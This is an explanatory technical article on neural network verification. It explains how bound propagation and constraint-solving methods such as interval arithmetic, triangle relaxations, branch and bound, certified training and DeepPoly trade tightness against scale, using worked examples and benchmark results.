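# Bound propagation and constraint solving for neural network verification: how tightness trades against scale

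## What it means to verify a neural network

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof to check that a trained network's output stays within stated limits for every input in a region. Testing cannot do this because each test covers one input and a region of real-valued inputs holds infinitely many, so a network can pass every test and still fail on an input nobody tried. For example, a change to an image's pixels too slight for a person to notice can switch the label an image classifier gives it. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example. A verifier tries either to prove that the region contains no such input or to find one.

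Verifiers trade tightness, which is how close a computed limit lies to the true extreme value, against scale, which is how large a network they can handle in reasonable time. Fast verifiers compute output limits wider than the true range, sometimes too wide to prove anything. Slower ones narrow the limits, but exact verification is NP-complete, and in the worst case an exact method's running time doubles with each neuron it must examine case by case.

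### Networks, regions and properties

A feed-forward network passes a list of numbers through a sequence of layers, with no loops. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights W, adds a vector of biases b, and applies an activation function to every resulting number. For layer i, with a₀ standing for the network's input,

zᵢ = Wᵢaᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ, and aᵢ = ReLU(zᵢ).

The rectified linear unit (ReLU) is the function max(0, z), which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. Its input z is the neuron's pre-activation. The last layer usually has no ReLU. Training sets the weights and biases, and a verifier treats them as constants.

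*Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2020) states the verification problem as an implication: if the input x lies in a set X, then the output f(x) lies in a set Y. X is the input region, and membership in Y is the property to be verified.

Two shapes of region are common. The L-infinity box around a reference input c contains every x with |xᵢ − cᵢ| ≤ ε for each coordinate i, so every pixel in an image may shift by up to ε at the same time. The L2 ball contains every x whose straight-line distance from c is at most ε. The box is easier to work with because two linear inequalities per input describe it exactly, while a finite set of linear inequalities can only approximate the ball's curved surface. Albarghouthi's textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) gives the example of a circle of radius 1. The best box around it is the square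 from −1 to 1 in each coordinate, but there is no best polygon, because adding more edges always allows a closer fit. The square has about 27% more area than the circle, and the fit is much worse in many dimensions. With n inputs, the corners of the box around a ball lie √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface does, which is 28 times as far for an image of 784 pixels.

The region need not surround a reference input. In one of Albarghouthi's examples, a network helps an aircraft avoid collisions by scoring each possible manoeuvre and recommending the one with the lowest score. If the other aircraft is slow and at least 55,947 feet away, and one's own aircraft is fast, the score for doing nothing should be below 1,500. Here the region is a set of ranges for distance and speed, and the property is an inequality on one output. For a classifier, the usual property is robustness,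 which requires the correct label's score to exceed every other score throughout the region.

*Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2019) reduces each such property to a single number by adding layers to the end of the network. If the property is that some weighted sum of outputs c·y exceeds b, one extra layer computes c·y − b. The property holds exactly when the minimum of this new output over the region is positive, and that minimum is the margin by which it holds. Properties joined by "and" or "or" need a few more layers that take minima or maxima. Verification thus becomes a minimization problem, which is why so much of the work on it concerns bounds.

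A counterexample is an input in the region whose output violates the property. One counterexample proves that the property does not hold over the region, and checking it takes a single run of the network.

### Soundness and completeness

A verifier can report that a property holds, that it fails, or that the result is unknown. It is sound if it never reports that a false property holds. It is complete if, given enough time, it always proves the property or finds a counterexample. Under Liu and colleagues' definition, a complete verifier never returns "unknown" and never reports a violation when the property holds.

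Soundness by itself is a weak demand, since a program that always answered "unknown" would meet it. It is also compatible with very poor bounds. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* makes the point formally: the 2026 paper proves that any verifier which works with a set containing all of the network's behaviours is sound, however much larger than necessary that set may be. What a loose verifier loses is the ability to prove things that are true. (All of this assumes exact arithmetic on real numbers. Computers round, and a verifier that is sound on paper can go wrong for that reason alone.)

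### Stable and unstable neurons

The weighted sums in a network are linear and easy to handle, but some of the ReLUs cause difficulty. Suppose a verifier has proved that a neuron's pre-activation z stays between a lower bound l and an upper bound u over the whole region. If l ≥ 0, the neuron always passes its input unchanged, so the verifier can replace ReLU(z) with z. If u ≤ 0, the neuron always outputs zero. In both cases the neuron is stable. If l < 0 < u, the neuron is unstable, meaning that the bounds don't rule out either behavior.

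Whether a neuron counts as stable therefore depends on both the region and the tightness of the bounds. If a neuron's pre-activation actually ranges from 0.1 to 2 but the verifier can only prove a range from −0.5 to 3, it must treat the neuron as unstable, which adds work that tighter bounds would avoid.

Once every neuron is stable, the network reduces to one linear formula, c₀ + c₁x₁ + … + cₙxₙ. Over a box, this formula reaches its maximum when each input with a positive coefficient is at the top of its range and each input with a negative coefficient is at the bottom, so finding the maximum takes no search.

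### The running example

*Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification* (Hjort and Rezine, 2026) gives a small network that illustrates most of what goes wrong in verification. Its two inputs, x and y, each range over [0, 1]. Its two hidden neurons compute ReLU(x) and ReLU(y − x), and the output is their sum.

The first neuron has pre-activation x, which is never negative, so it is stable and simply equals x. The second has pre-activation y − x, which runs from −1 (at x = 1, y = 0) to 1 (at x = 0, y = 1). It is unstable, and it is the only unstable neuron in the network. The output is therefore x + ReLU(y − x), and two cases cover it:

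- where y ≥ x, the output is x + (y − x) = y;
- where y ≤ x, the output is x + 0 = x.

So the network computes max(x, y). Liu and colleagues mention this standard identity as a way to build max-pooling layers, which output the largest of several values, from ReLUs. Since both inputs lie in [0, 1], the output does too. It is 0 when x = y = 0 and 1 whenever either input is 1, so the exact range is [0, 1].

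The property to prove is that the network's output never exceeds 1. This is true, and the maximum output is exactly 1, so no sound method can give an upper bound below 1. Each method described below computes an upper bound for this network. Any bound above 1 is loose, and a method that stops with such a bound has failed to prove a true property of a network with only one unstable neuron.

### The triangle relaxation

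What should a verifier do with an unstable neuron if it wants to avoid treating the two cases separately? The usual answer is a relaxation, a larger and simpler set that contains every behaviour of the network and possibly some that cannot occur. Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, replaced the equation a = ReLU(z) with three linear inequalities:

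a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, and a ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The first two are true because max(0, z) is at least as large as 0 and at least as large as z. The third is the straight line from the point (l, 0) to the point (u, u), where the graph of the ReLU enters and leaves the interval. The graph bends upwards, so it lies on or below that line. Together the three inequalities enclose a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), and no smaller convex region contains the graph. (A region is convex if the straight segment between any two of its points stays inside it. Solvers can optimise over convex regions efficiently.)

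The area of the triangle is u·|l|/2, so bounds of −1 and 1 give an area of 0.5, and bounds of −2 and 2 give an area of 2. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) uses a similar area to measure relaxation error, but replaces the two lower edges with a single line, a ≥ αz, where α is between 0 and 1. Errors compound across layers because loose bounds at one layer make larger triangles there, which make the bounds at the next layer looser. Ehlers used the same dependence to tighten bounds, first computing l and u for every neuron with simple interval arithmetic, then narrowing them with a linear program (an optimisation of a linear expression under linear inequalities). The narrower bounds gave smaller triangles, which could be used to narrow the bounds again.

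A relaxation can prove a property but cannot by itself disprove one. The relaxed set contains every output the network can produce, so if no point in the set violates the property, neither does the network. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) extends this to partial relaxations, which restore the exact ReLU for some neurons and leave the rest relaxed. It shows that a contradiction found at any stage still holds when all the neurons are exact.

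A violation in the relaxed set does not prove that the network violates the property. In the running example at x = y = 0.6, the second neuron's pre-activation z is 0, so its true output is 0 and the network's output is 0.6. With l = −1 and u = 1, the triangle allows a to be as large as 0.5 when z = 0. The relaxed set therefore contains a point with output 1.1, which violates the property, but no input to the network produces that output. A verifier can run the real network on the input from such a point. If the real output violates the property, that input disproves the property. If it does not, as here, the question stays open.

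### Branch and bound

Branch and bound settles such questions by dividing a problem into cases, computing bounds for each, discarding every case whose bounds prove the property, and splitting the remaining ones again. Bunel and colleagues showed that several verifiers, some originating in logic and others in optimisation, are instances of this scheme. They differ in which remaining case they choose next, how they split it, and how they compute bounds for the resulting cases.

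When the problem is reduced to a single number, so that the property holds if the minimum is positive, the procedure needs two kinds of bound. A relaxation gives a lower bound on the minimum in each case, and a positive lower bound proves the property for that case. The output at any actual input is an upper bound on the minimum. If that output is below zero, the input is a counterexample and the search stops.

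There are two natural ways to split. One divides the input region into smaller regions, such as by halving one input's range, which tends to narrow the bounds of every neuron at once. This works well with five inputs but badly with thousands. The other picks an unstable neuron and treats its two states separately, adding z ≥ 0 and a = z in one case and z ≤ 0 and a = 0 in the other, which removes that neuron's relaxation error in both cases. The two-line derivation of max(x, y) above used this second kind of split, and one split was enough because only one neuron was unstable. Once a case fixes the state of every neuron, the remaining problem is a linear program that a solver can solve exactly, so branch and bound can turn an incomplete relaxation into a complete verifier.

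Splitting s neurons can produce 2ˢ cases, which is more than a billion for 30 neurons. In practice, most branches close long before that, and how early they close depends on how tight the bounds are. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) notes that each ReLU neuron made stable by tighter bounds halves the worst-case search, so stabilizing ten neurons reduces it by a factor of 1,024. However, the verifier has to recompute the bounds in every case, so the smaller search may not justify the extra computation. Branch and bound is now the dominant approach, and *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) lists the leading tools αβ-CROWN and Marabou among those that use it.

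### Two families of methods

Methods for obtaining the bounds fall into two broad families. Bound propagation computes them from the network's weights, without calling a general solver. It starts from the input region, works out what the first layer can produce, feeds that into the second, and continues to the output. This requires a few passes over the weights, much like running the network a few times. Methods in this family differ mainly in what they carry from one layer to the next: two numbers per neuron, a pair of linear expressions in the inputs, or a geometric set. Methods that carry less are more affected by the dependency problem, the looseness that arises when a method treats two quantities computed from the same input as if they varied independently.

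Constraint encoding expresses the whole network and the negated property as constraints for a solver. For the running example, the constraints are 0 ≤ x ≤ 1, 0 ≤ y ≤ 1, z = y − x, a = ReLU(z) and x + a > 1. A solution would be a counterexample. If the solver proves that there is none, the property holds. Because the solver handles all the layers together, it can use relations between neurons that a layer-by-layer pass discards.

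Albarghouthi calls the families abstraction-based and constraint-based, and notes that the literature also calls them approximate and complete. The second pair of names fits less well, because a constraint encoding is complete only if it represents each ReLU exactly. Replacing a = ReLU(z) with the triangle's three inequalities turns the encoding into a linear program, which is much faster to solve but no longer complete. Semidefinite encodings, which use a richer kind of convex constraint, are also relaxations. The families also overlap in practice. The triangle needs values for l and u, which usually come from bound propagation, and a quick propagation pass can remove the stable neurons before the solver starts.

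"Constraint programming" can mean any encoding given to a solver, whether the solver handles integer, logical or semidefinite constraints. It can also mean, more narrowly, a kind of solver that stores a domain of possible values for each variable and repeatedly shrinks the domains by removing values that some constraint rules out. Tsao and Talbot use the narrow sense, with intervals as the domains, in *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, a workshop paper from July 2026. Suppose the constraint is p = q + r, with q and r in [0, 1] and p in [1.5, 3]. The sum cannot exceed 2, so p shrinks to [1.5, 2]. Neither q nor r can exceed 1, so each must be at least 0.5. The second step uses the result of an operation to narrow its inputs. In the same way, a limit on the network's output can narrow the bounds on neurons in earlier layers. When no domain will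 shrink further, the solver splits one and repeats the process on each part, which is a form of branch and bound.

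## Interval bounds and networks trained to suit them

Interval bound propagation computes a lower and an upper bound for each neuron, layer by layer. It takes little computation, but on an ordinary network its bounds are usually too wide to prove anything. Yet *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes it as the core of all recent state-of-the-art methods for training networks that a verifier can certify.

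### How an interval passes through a layer

An interval [l, u] has a centre c = (l + u)/2 and a radius r = (u − l)/2. If a layer has weights W and biases b, the centre and radius after its linear step are

c′ = Wc + b and r′ = |W|r,

where |W| is the matrix W with every minus sign removed. The centre passes through like an ordinary input. The radius needs absolute values because a negative weight turns an interval round without narrowing it: if x lies in [0, 1], then −x lies in [−1, 0], which is just as wide. At the ReLU the method goes back to the two ends and applies the function to each, so [l, u] becomes [ReLU(l), ReLU(u)]. The same rule works for any activation function that never decreases.

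Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, estimated that propagating interval bounds takes about as much computation as two ordinary runs of the network. The centre-and-radius form needs two matrix multiplications per layer, whereas working with the ends directly would need four. Because robustness depends on the difference between two labels' scores, they also merged the subtraction into the final layer, which gives tighter bounds than bounding each score separately and then subtracting.

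### The dependency problem

Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019), in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks*, illustrate the weakness of intervals, known as the dependency problem, with the simple example x − x, which is always 0. If x lies in [0, 1], interval arithmetic computes [0, 1] − [0, 1] = [−1, 1], because it allows the first x to be 1 while the second is 0.

In the running example, both inputs have centre 0.5 and radius 0.5. The first hidden neuron's pre-activation, x, has the same centre and radius. The second, y − x, has centre 0 and radius 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. The pre-activation intervals are therefore [0, 1] and [−1, 1], and after the ReLUs both are [0, 1]. All four intervals are exact. The error comes from the final addition, which gives [0, 1] + [0, 1] = [0, 2], when the true range is [0, 1]. An output of 2 would require x = 1 and y − x = 1 together, and so y = 2, which is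 outside the input range. A large x makes y − x small, but two separate intervals can't represent this dependence.

Splitting on the unstable neuron doesn't help here. Where y ≥ x, the output is x + (y − x), which equals y, but interval arithmetic bounds x and y − x separately. Each lies in [0, 1], so its upper bound on the sum is still 2. Splitting the input region does help, but slowly. If the range of x is divided into n equal strips, the largest upper bound over the strips is 1 + 1/n. This is 1.01 for a hundred strips and stays above 1 for any finite number.

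The excess grows with depth. Suppose a network finds the largest of four inputs by using the running example three times, first on each pair and then on the two results. Each pair's result has the interval [0, 2], so the last comparison gives [0, 2] + ReLU([−2, 2]) = [0, 4]. Each further round doubles the upper bound. After ten rounds, with 1,024 inputs, the upper bound is 1,024, while the true maximum is still 1.

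Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, calculated how fast interval bounds loosen in networks with random weights. They began with networks that have no ReLUs. For inputs that vary by ±ε, the true output radius of such a network is |W_L···W₁|ε and the interval radius is |W_L|···|W₁|ε. The interval radius can be larger because the absolute values are taken before the matrices are multiplied, so terms of opposite sign can't cancel. They measure tightness as the true radius divided by the interval radius, so a value of 1 means the interval bound is exact.

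A sum of d random terms with mixed signs has a typical size of about √d, while the sum of their absolute values grows like d. The tightness of two random layers with d neurons between them therefore falls like 1/√d. For d = 500 it is about 0.056, which makes the interval 18 times too wide. Each further pair of layers multiplies the excess width by at least the same factor, so six layers of that width give an interval more than 5,000 times too wide. Rescaling the weights doesn't change the tightness, because it scales both radii equally. ReLUs reduce the effect slightly (by a factor of about √2 for two wide layers), but when Mao and colleagues measured a seven-layer image classifier before training, tightness still fell polynomially with width and exponentially with depth.

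### What intervals can and cannot prove

The looseness of interval bounds depends on both the function and how the network computes it. For example, we can add a layer to the running example that computes 1 − ReLU(1 − v), where v is the original output. This layer leaves values up to 1 unchanged and reduces larger values to 1, so the new network still computes max(x, y) over the input region. Interval propagation now gives [0, 2] for v, [−1, 1] for 1 − v, [0, 1] after the ReLU, and [0, 1] for the output, which is its exact range.

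Baader and colleagues used this kind of clipping to prove that, for any continuous function f on a closed and bounded region and any error δ > 0, there is a single ReLU network whose interval bounds are within δ of the true minimum and maximum of f on every box in the region. Their construction cuts the graph of f into horizontal slices of height δ/2 and builds a small network for each slice, clipped so that its interval bounds cannot exceed the height of the slice. For any box, at most four slices contribute error. *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (2020) extended the result to a wider class of activation functions.

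So if a network is accurate and robust, another network exists that is almost as accurate and that interval bounds can certify as robust. The theorem gives no method for training it. The construction also covers the input space with a grid whose size grows exponentially with the number of inputs, which makes it impractical for images.

Two years later, the same three researchers published a result that seems to contradict this. In *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) considered a network that classifies points on a line by the sign of its output, and three points, −2, 0 and 2, with labels −, + and −. Neighbouring points are 2 apart, so a network could in principle keep the right label at every distance below 1 from each point. They proved that no feed-forward ReLU network, whatever its shape, lets intervals verify this for every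 radius below 1.

The function 1 − |x| shows the difficulty. A network can compute it as 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which is positive between −1 and 1 and negative beyond. On [−r, r], each ReLU has the interval [0, r], so the lower bound on the output is 1 − 2r, although the true minimum is 1 − r. Interval bounds can therefore certify that the output is positive around x = 0 only for radii below 0.5.

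A better network for the same task would raise that figure, but no network can raise it to 1. Any network that classifies the three points this robustly must output 0 at −1 and at 1, because its output is continuous and changes sign there. Mirman and colleagues proved that whenever a ReLU network takes the same value at two points on a line, some interval strictly between them has interval bounds that include that value. So some interval inside (−1, 1) has bounds that include 0, even though the output is positive throughout that interval.

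The two theorems are consistent because the positive one always leaves an error δ. Applied to 1 − |x|, it gives a network whose lower bound on [−r, r] is at least 1 − r − δ, which is positive when r < 1 − δ. With δ = 0.01, intervals can certify any radius below 0.99. A radius of 0.999 needs a different network, and no single network works for every radius below 1.

Mirman and colleagues present their results as explaining the gap between certified and ordinary accuracy. The three-point theorem alone can explain little of it, since it concerns only radii arbitrarily close to half the distance between points. Their theorem on networks with one hidden layer also rules out some proofs at smaller radii. If points are spaced 2 apart with alternating labels, and there are at least 2/α + 5 of them (rounding 2/α up), intervals cannot prove any such network robust at radius α around every point. At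 α = 0.5, nine points are too many. A single hidden layer is always enough if the network only has to be robust, without an interval proof. Interval proofs can therefore require extra layers, although extra layers make intervals loose in a network with random weights.

### Training for the bound

Certified training puts the bound inside the training loss, the number that training tries to reduce. Gowal and colleagues computed a worst case for each training image, in which the correct label's score sits at its lower bound and every other score at its upper bound. Their loss was

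κ × (loss on the actual scores) + (1 − κ) × (loss on the worst-case scores).

Starting with the full perturbation made training unstable. The schedule therefore began with κ = 1 and ε = 0, which is ordinary training, then gradually lowered κ to 0.5 and raised ε to its target. The weights adapted until the interval bounds became fairly tight.

In 2018, interval training beat much more elaborate methods on verified error, the share of test images without a proof that the network labels them correctly throughout the region. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, it cut the best verified error for a single network from 19.32% to 8.05% at ε = 0.3, with pixels scaled from 0 to 1. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, it cut verified error from 78.22% to 67.96% at ε = 8/255, which allows each colour value to shift by up to 8 of its 255 brightness steps.

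For those final figures, Gowal and colleagues checked each test image with an exact mixed-integer solver instead of interval bounds. They gave the solver ten minutes per image and used a linear relaxation if it ran out of time. They counted any image still unresolved as a failure.

### Why tighter bounds trained worse networks

In practice, training with a tighter relaxation has usually given worse results than training with a looser one, even though a strictly tighter relaxation can certify any weights that the looser one can. With a perfect search for weights, the tighter one could never do worse. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) tested this in *On the Paradox of Certified Training* by training the same networks with five relaxations on four image datasets, then certifying each network with the relaxation used to train it.

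Apart from intervals, their relaxations were these:

- hBox keeps exact linear expressions through stable neurons and uses intervals at unstable ones.
- DeepZ encloses each unstable ReLU between two parallel lines.
- CROWN uses the top edge of the triangle relaxation and one of its two lower edges, whichever leaves less area.
- CROWN-IBP (R) computes all the intermediate bounds with intervals and uses CROWN only for the output.

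The tightness score for each relaxation is the area under a curve showing the share of images it could certify as ε grew, measured on an MNIST network with standard training. The table lists this score next to the percentage of test images certified after training, at ε = 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10, using convolutional networks for both.

| Relaxation | Tightness | Continuous | Low sensitivity | MNIST certified | CIFAR-10 certified |
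|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.73 | yes | yes | 86.8 | 29.0 |
| hBox | 1.76 | no | yes | 83.7 | 20.0 |
| CROWN-IBP (R) | 2.15 | no | no | 75.4 | 24.3 |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | yes | no | 69.8 | 22.8 |
| CROWN | 3.36 | no | no | 70.2 | out of memory |

Intervals gave the best result in five of the six combinations of dataset and network. In the sixth, a fully connected network on FashionMNIST (small images of clothing), CROWN-IBP (R) did better, with 41.1% against 40.4% for intervals.

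Jovanović and colleagues propose the two middle columns as the explanation. Training moves the weights a little at a time in whichever direction lowers the loss, and this works badly if the loss jumps. CROWN's loss jumps because CROWN switches between lower edges. In one of their examples the output is 1 + ReLU(x + w), with x in [−1, 1] and w a weight. While w ≤ 0, CROWN uses the edge a ≥ 0 and gets a lower bound of 1, which is the true minimum. When w rises above 0, CROWN switches to a ≥ z, and the bound drops to w, which is close to 0. The interval bound is 1 on both sides of w = 0. The loss for hBox also jumps, where a neuron changes between stable and unstable.

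Sensitivity describes how complicated the bound is as a function of the weights. The slope of the triangle's top edge, u/(u − l), is a ratio of two quantities that both depend on the weights in earlier layers, and such ratios compound from layer to layer. If only the first layer's weights change, along a fixed direction, interval bounds are piecewise linear. In a network with three linear layers of 100 neurons, the bounds from DeepZ or CROWN can be ratios of polynomials of degree up to 60,000. Such a function can have many local optima where training gets stuck.

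The table alone is weak evidence because it covers only five relaxations and two yes-or-no properties. A more controlled experiment supports the role of jumps. In *Why Tighter Convex Relaxations Harm Certified Training* (2022), Jovanović and colleagues deliberately loosened interval training, either by a constant amount or by an amount that jumped up and down as the bounds moved. The jumping versions were all tighter than the constant one. At one setting, the constant version certified 80.0% of MNIST images and a version with few jumps certified 81.8%, so the extra tightness helped. A version with a thousand times as many jumps certified 57.0%. They also tried to repair the tighter relaxations directly, but fixing one property tended to damage another, and none of the repaired versions outperformed intervals. They concluded that changing the training procedure was more promising than designing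 another relaxation.

### What interval training does to a network

Jovanović and colleagues explain why the alternatives to intervals fail, and Mao and colleagues explain why intervals succeed and how this limits the network. Without ReLUs, intervals are exact for two layers only if all paths from any given input to any given output push that output in the same direction. The paths' contributions then never cancel, so using the weights' absolute values doesn't loosen the bounds. This is a severe restriction. If the two layers multiply to a 100-by-100 matrix with no zero weights, the designer can freely choose the signs of at most 199 of its 10,000 entries.

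Interval training pushes real networks towards this condition. Mao and colleagues trained one small architecture in several ways on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255. Adversarial training, which trains on the worst inputs an attack can find and uses no bounds, gave 81.2% standard accuracy (accuracy on unaltered images) and a tightness of 0.001. Interval training raised tightness to 0.803, but standard accuracy fell to 63.0%, and a tight verifier could certify only 51.3% of the images.

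SABR computes the interval loss over a small box around an adversarial example instead of over the whole region. It produced an intermediate tightness of 0.182, with higher standard accuracy (75.6%) and certified accuracy (57.7%) than pure interval training. Robustness evidently does not require high tightness. SABR's loss is not a sound bound on the worst case, but this does not matter in training because a sound verifier checks the finished network. At the larger ε = 8/255, SABR's tightness rose to 0.950, and its certified accuracy of 31.2% was almost the same as that of pure interval training.

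The theory also predicts that networks trained this way should be wide rather than deep. Mao and colleagues trained networks of 3 to 13 layers with interval bounds, and certified accuracy on the training images peaked at seven layers. Widening a seven-layer network to as much as 16 times its usual width kept raising this accuracy, but by smaller and smaller amounts.

Most later methods therefore combine intervals with other techniques. De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024) explain why in *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*. Intervals alone can verify a network trained purely on interval bounds, but its standard accuracy suffers. Branch-and-bound verifiers had meanwhile become good enough to certify networks with loose interval bounds, so training no longer had to make those bounds as tight. One result is MTL-IBP, whose loss is a weighted average of the loss on an adversarial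 example and the interval loss. Changing the weight moves it from pure adversarial training to pure interval training.

Tighter relaxations have since made some progress in training. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) replaces the loss at the current weights with its average over small random changes to those weights, which smooths out its jumps. Tight relaxations then beat the best existing methods in many settings on the same architecture. This is good evidence for the diagnosis of Jovanović and colleagues, since the relaxations stayed tight and only the loss became smoother. But *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) still calls intervals the method of choice for computing bounds in training, with tighter techniques preferred inside complete verifiers.

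### Certifying the trained networks

The 2026 verification competition included a benchmark built to measure how much work such training leaves for the verifier. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes six image classifiers that Kaulen trained with MTL-IBP. He used CTRAIN, an open-source library that *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) also uses for its experiments. Kaulen ran the branch-and-bound verifier αβ-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. CNN-7 is a standard seven-layer convolutional network, and TinyImageNet is a harder dataset with 200 classes.

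| Dataset and ε | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Unfinished checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 658 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 1,433 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 134 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 132 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 236 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 401 |

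On CIFAR-10 at the larger radius, 8/255, the share of images certified has risen modestly since 2018, from 32.04% in the work of Gowal and colleagues to 35.49% for the better of these two networks.

Of the 60,000 checks, 2,994 were still unfinished after 1,000 seconds, having used about 35 days of computing time in total without a result. These were concentrated on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, while barely 1% of checks on the networks trained for 8/255 were unfinished. This fits Mao and colleagues' finding that training on larger interval regions produces tighter networks, which are easier to verify but less accurate.

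The competition benchmark is a sample of 60 of these checks, ten per network. For six of each ten, αβ-CROWN had either needed more than 100 seconds or failed to reach a result. Ladner and colleagues describe complete verification as a growing bottleneck for certified training, and the wide network at 2/255 is an example. It is more accurate than the standard network on unaltered images, but its certified accuracy is almost six points lower, and 14.33% of its checks did not finish, against 6.58% for the standard network. If the unfinished images count as uncertified, the wide network's robust accuracy could be from 60.28% to 74.61%, and the standard network's from 66.04% to 72.62%. Because these ranges overlap, nobody can tell which network is more robust until a verifier completes the remaining checks.

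## Symbolic intervals on aircraft collision-avoidance networks

Symbolic interval propagation bounds each neuron's value above and below with linear expressions in the network's inputs, whereas interval arithmetic uses two numbers. This removes much of the dependency problem and requires no special training, so it is well suited to verifying already trained networks without changing them. The usual test case is ACAS Xu, a set of small collision-avoidance networks for unmanned aircraft.

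### Carrying expressions through the layers

*Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018) presents ReluVal, a verifier that uses symbolic intervals. The paper illustrates the method with a toy steering network whose inputs are a distance p between 4 and 6 and an angle q between 1 and 5. The network's two hidden neurons compute 2p + 3q and p + q. Its output is the first value minus the second and must not exceed 20.

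Interval arithmetic gives the hidden neurons the ranges [11, 27] and [5, 11]. Because of the dependency problem, it then gives the output the range [0, 22], which is too wide to prove the property. Symbolic propagation keeps the neurons' expressions, 2p + 3q and p + q. Both are positive throughout the region, so the ReLUs leave them unchanged, and the output is (2p + 3q) − (p + q) = p + 2q. This lies between 6 and 16, which proves the property.

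In deeper layers, a neuron's lower and upper expressions may differ. To form the upper expression of a weighted sum, the verifier uses the upper expression of each neuron with a positive weight and the lower expression of each neuron with a negative weight. It swaps these choices to form the lower expression. The verifier can then find an expression's minimum or maximum over the box without a search. As long as every ReLU is stable, the two expressions are identical and the bounds are exact.

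### What an unstable ReLU costs

An unstable ReLU has no single linear expression, so the verifier has to approximate it. ReluVal replaces the lower expression with 0. It keeps the upper expression if that expression is positive everywhere in the region, and otherwise replaces it with its largest value there. In the running example, the unstable neuron's pre-activation y − x runs from −1 to 1, so its bounds after the ReLU are the constants 0 and 1. The output x + ReLU(y − x) then lies between x and x + 1, which gives the range [0, 2]. This is no better than plain intervals, because the constant upper bound no longer contains the −x that would have cancelled the x in the output.

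The same group's next verifier, Neurify, keeps a sloped line on each side. Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks*, relax ReLU(z), for z between l and u, to

u/(u − l) · z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u/(u − l) · (z − l).

The upper line is the top edge of the triangle relaxation, and the lower line runs parallel to it through the origin. With l = −1 and u = 1 the slope is ½, so the neuron's output lies between ½(y − x) and ½(y − x + 1). Adding x gives

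½(x + y) ≤ output ≤ ½(x + y + 1),

and the range is [0, 1.5]. Half of the −x has survived to cancel half of the x. (Hjort and Rezine credit ReluVal with the sloped lines too, but ReluVal's own paper describes the constants.)

The upper line's greatest error is −lu/(u − l), compared with u for ReluVal's constant upper bound. In this example, the errors are 0.5 and 1. Wang and colleagues found that, over whole networks, the sloped lines removed on average 59.64% more of the overestimation. However, Liu and colleagues point out that the sloped bounds do not always lie inside ReluVal's constant ones. The lower line falls below zero when z is negative, so for the unstable neuron on its own it allows outputs as low as −0.5, whereas ReluVal's constant lower bound correctly rules out anything below 0.

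### Substituting backwards

Both tools work forwards, rewriting each neuron in terms of the inputs before moving to the next layer. CROWN and DeepPoly instead start from the quantity being bounded and work backwards. *Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks* (2025) describes DeepPoly as one of the most widely used verifiers of its kind.

Each neuron has an upper and a lower linear bound in terms of its own pre-activation. To find an upper bound on a weighted sum of neurons in the previous layer, the method replaces each neuron with its upper line if its weight is positive and its lower line if its weight is negative, since a negative weight turns a smaller value into a larger sum. The method then rewrites the resulting weighted sum of pre-activations as a weighted sum of neurons one layer further back and repeats the substitution using the signs of the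 new weights. For a lower bound, it swaps the two lines.

When only inputs remain, the bound has the form c·x + d, and its maximum over the region has a closed form. Over an L-infinity box of radius ε around x₀, the maximum is c·x₀ + d plus ε times the sum of the absolute values of c's entries. Over an L2 ball, the last term is ε times the length of c. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) applies this closed form to networks that encode data for transmission.

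Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019), in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*, introduced DeepPoly with an example that shows what substitution gains. Two inputs s and t range over [−1, 1], and two hidden neurons compute a₁ = ReLU(s + t) and a₂ = ReLU(s − t). Both pre-activations lie in [−2, 2], so both neurons are unstable, with a range of [0, 2] after the ReLU. A neuron in the next layer adds them. Using the ranges alone, the sum could reach 4. Substituting the upper lines gives

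a₁ + a₂ ≤ ½(s + t) + 1 + ½(s − t) + 1 = s + 2 ≤ 3.

The true maximum is 2, so the bound is still loose, but t has cancelled.

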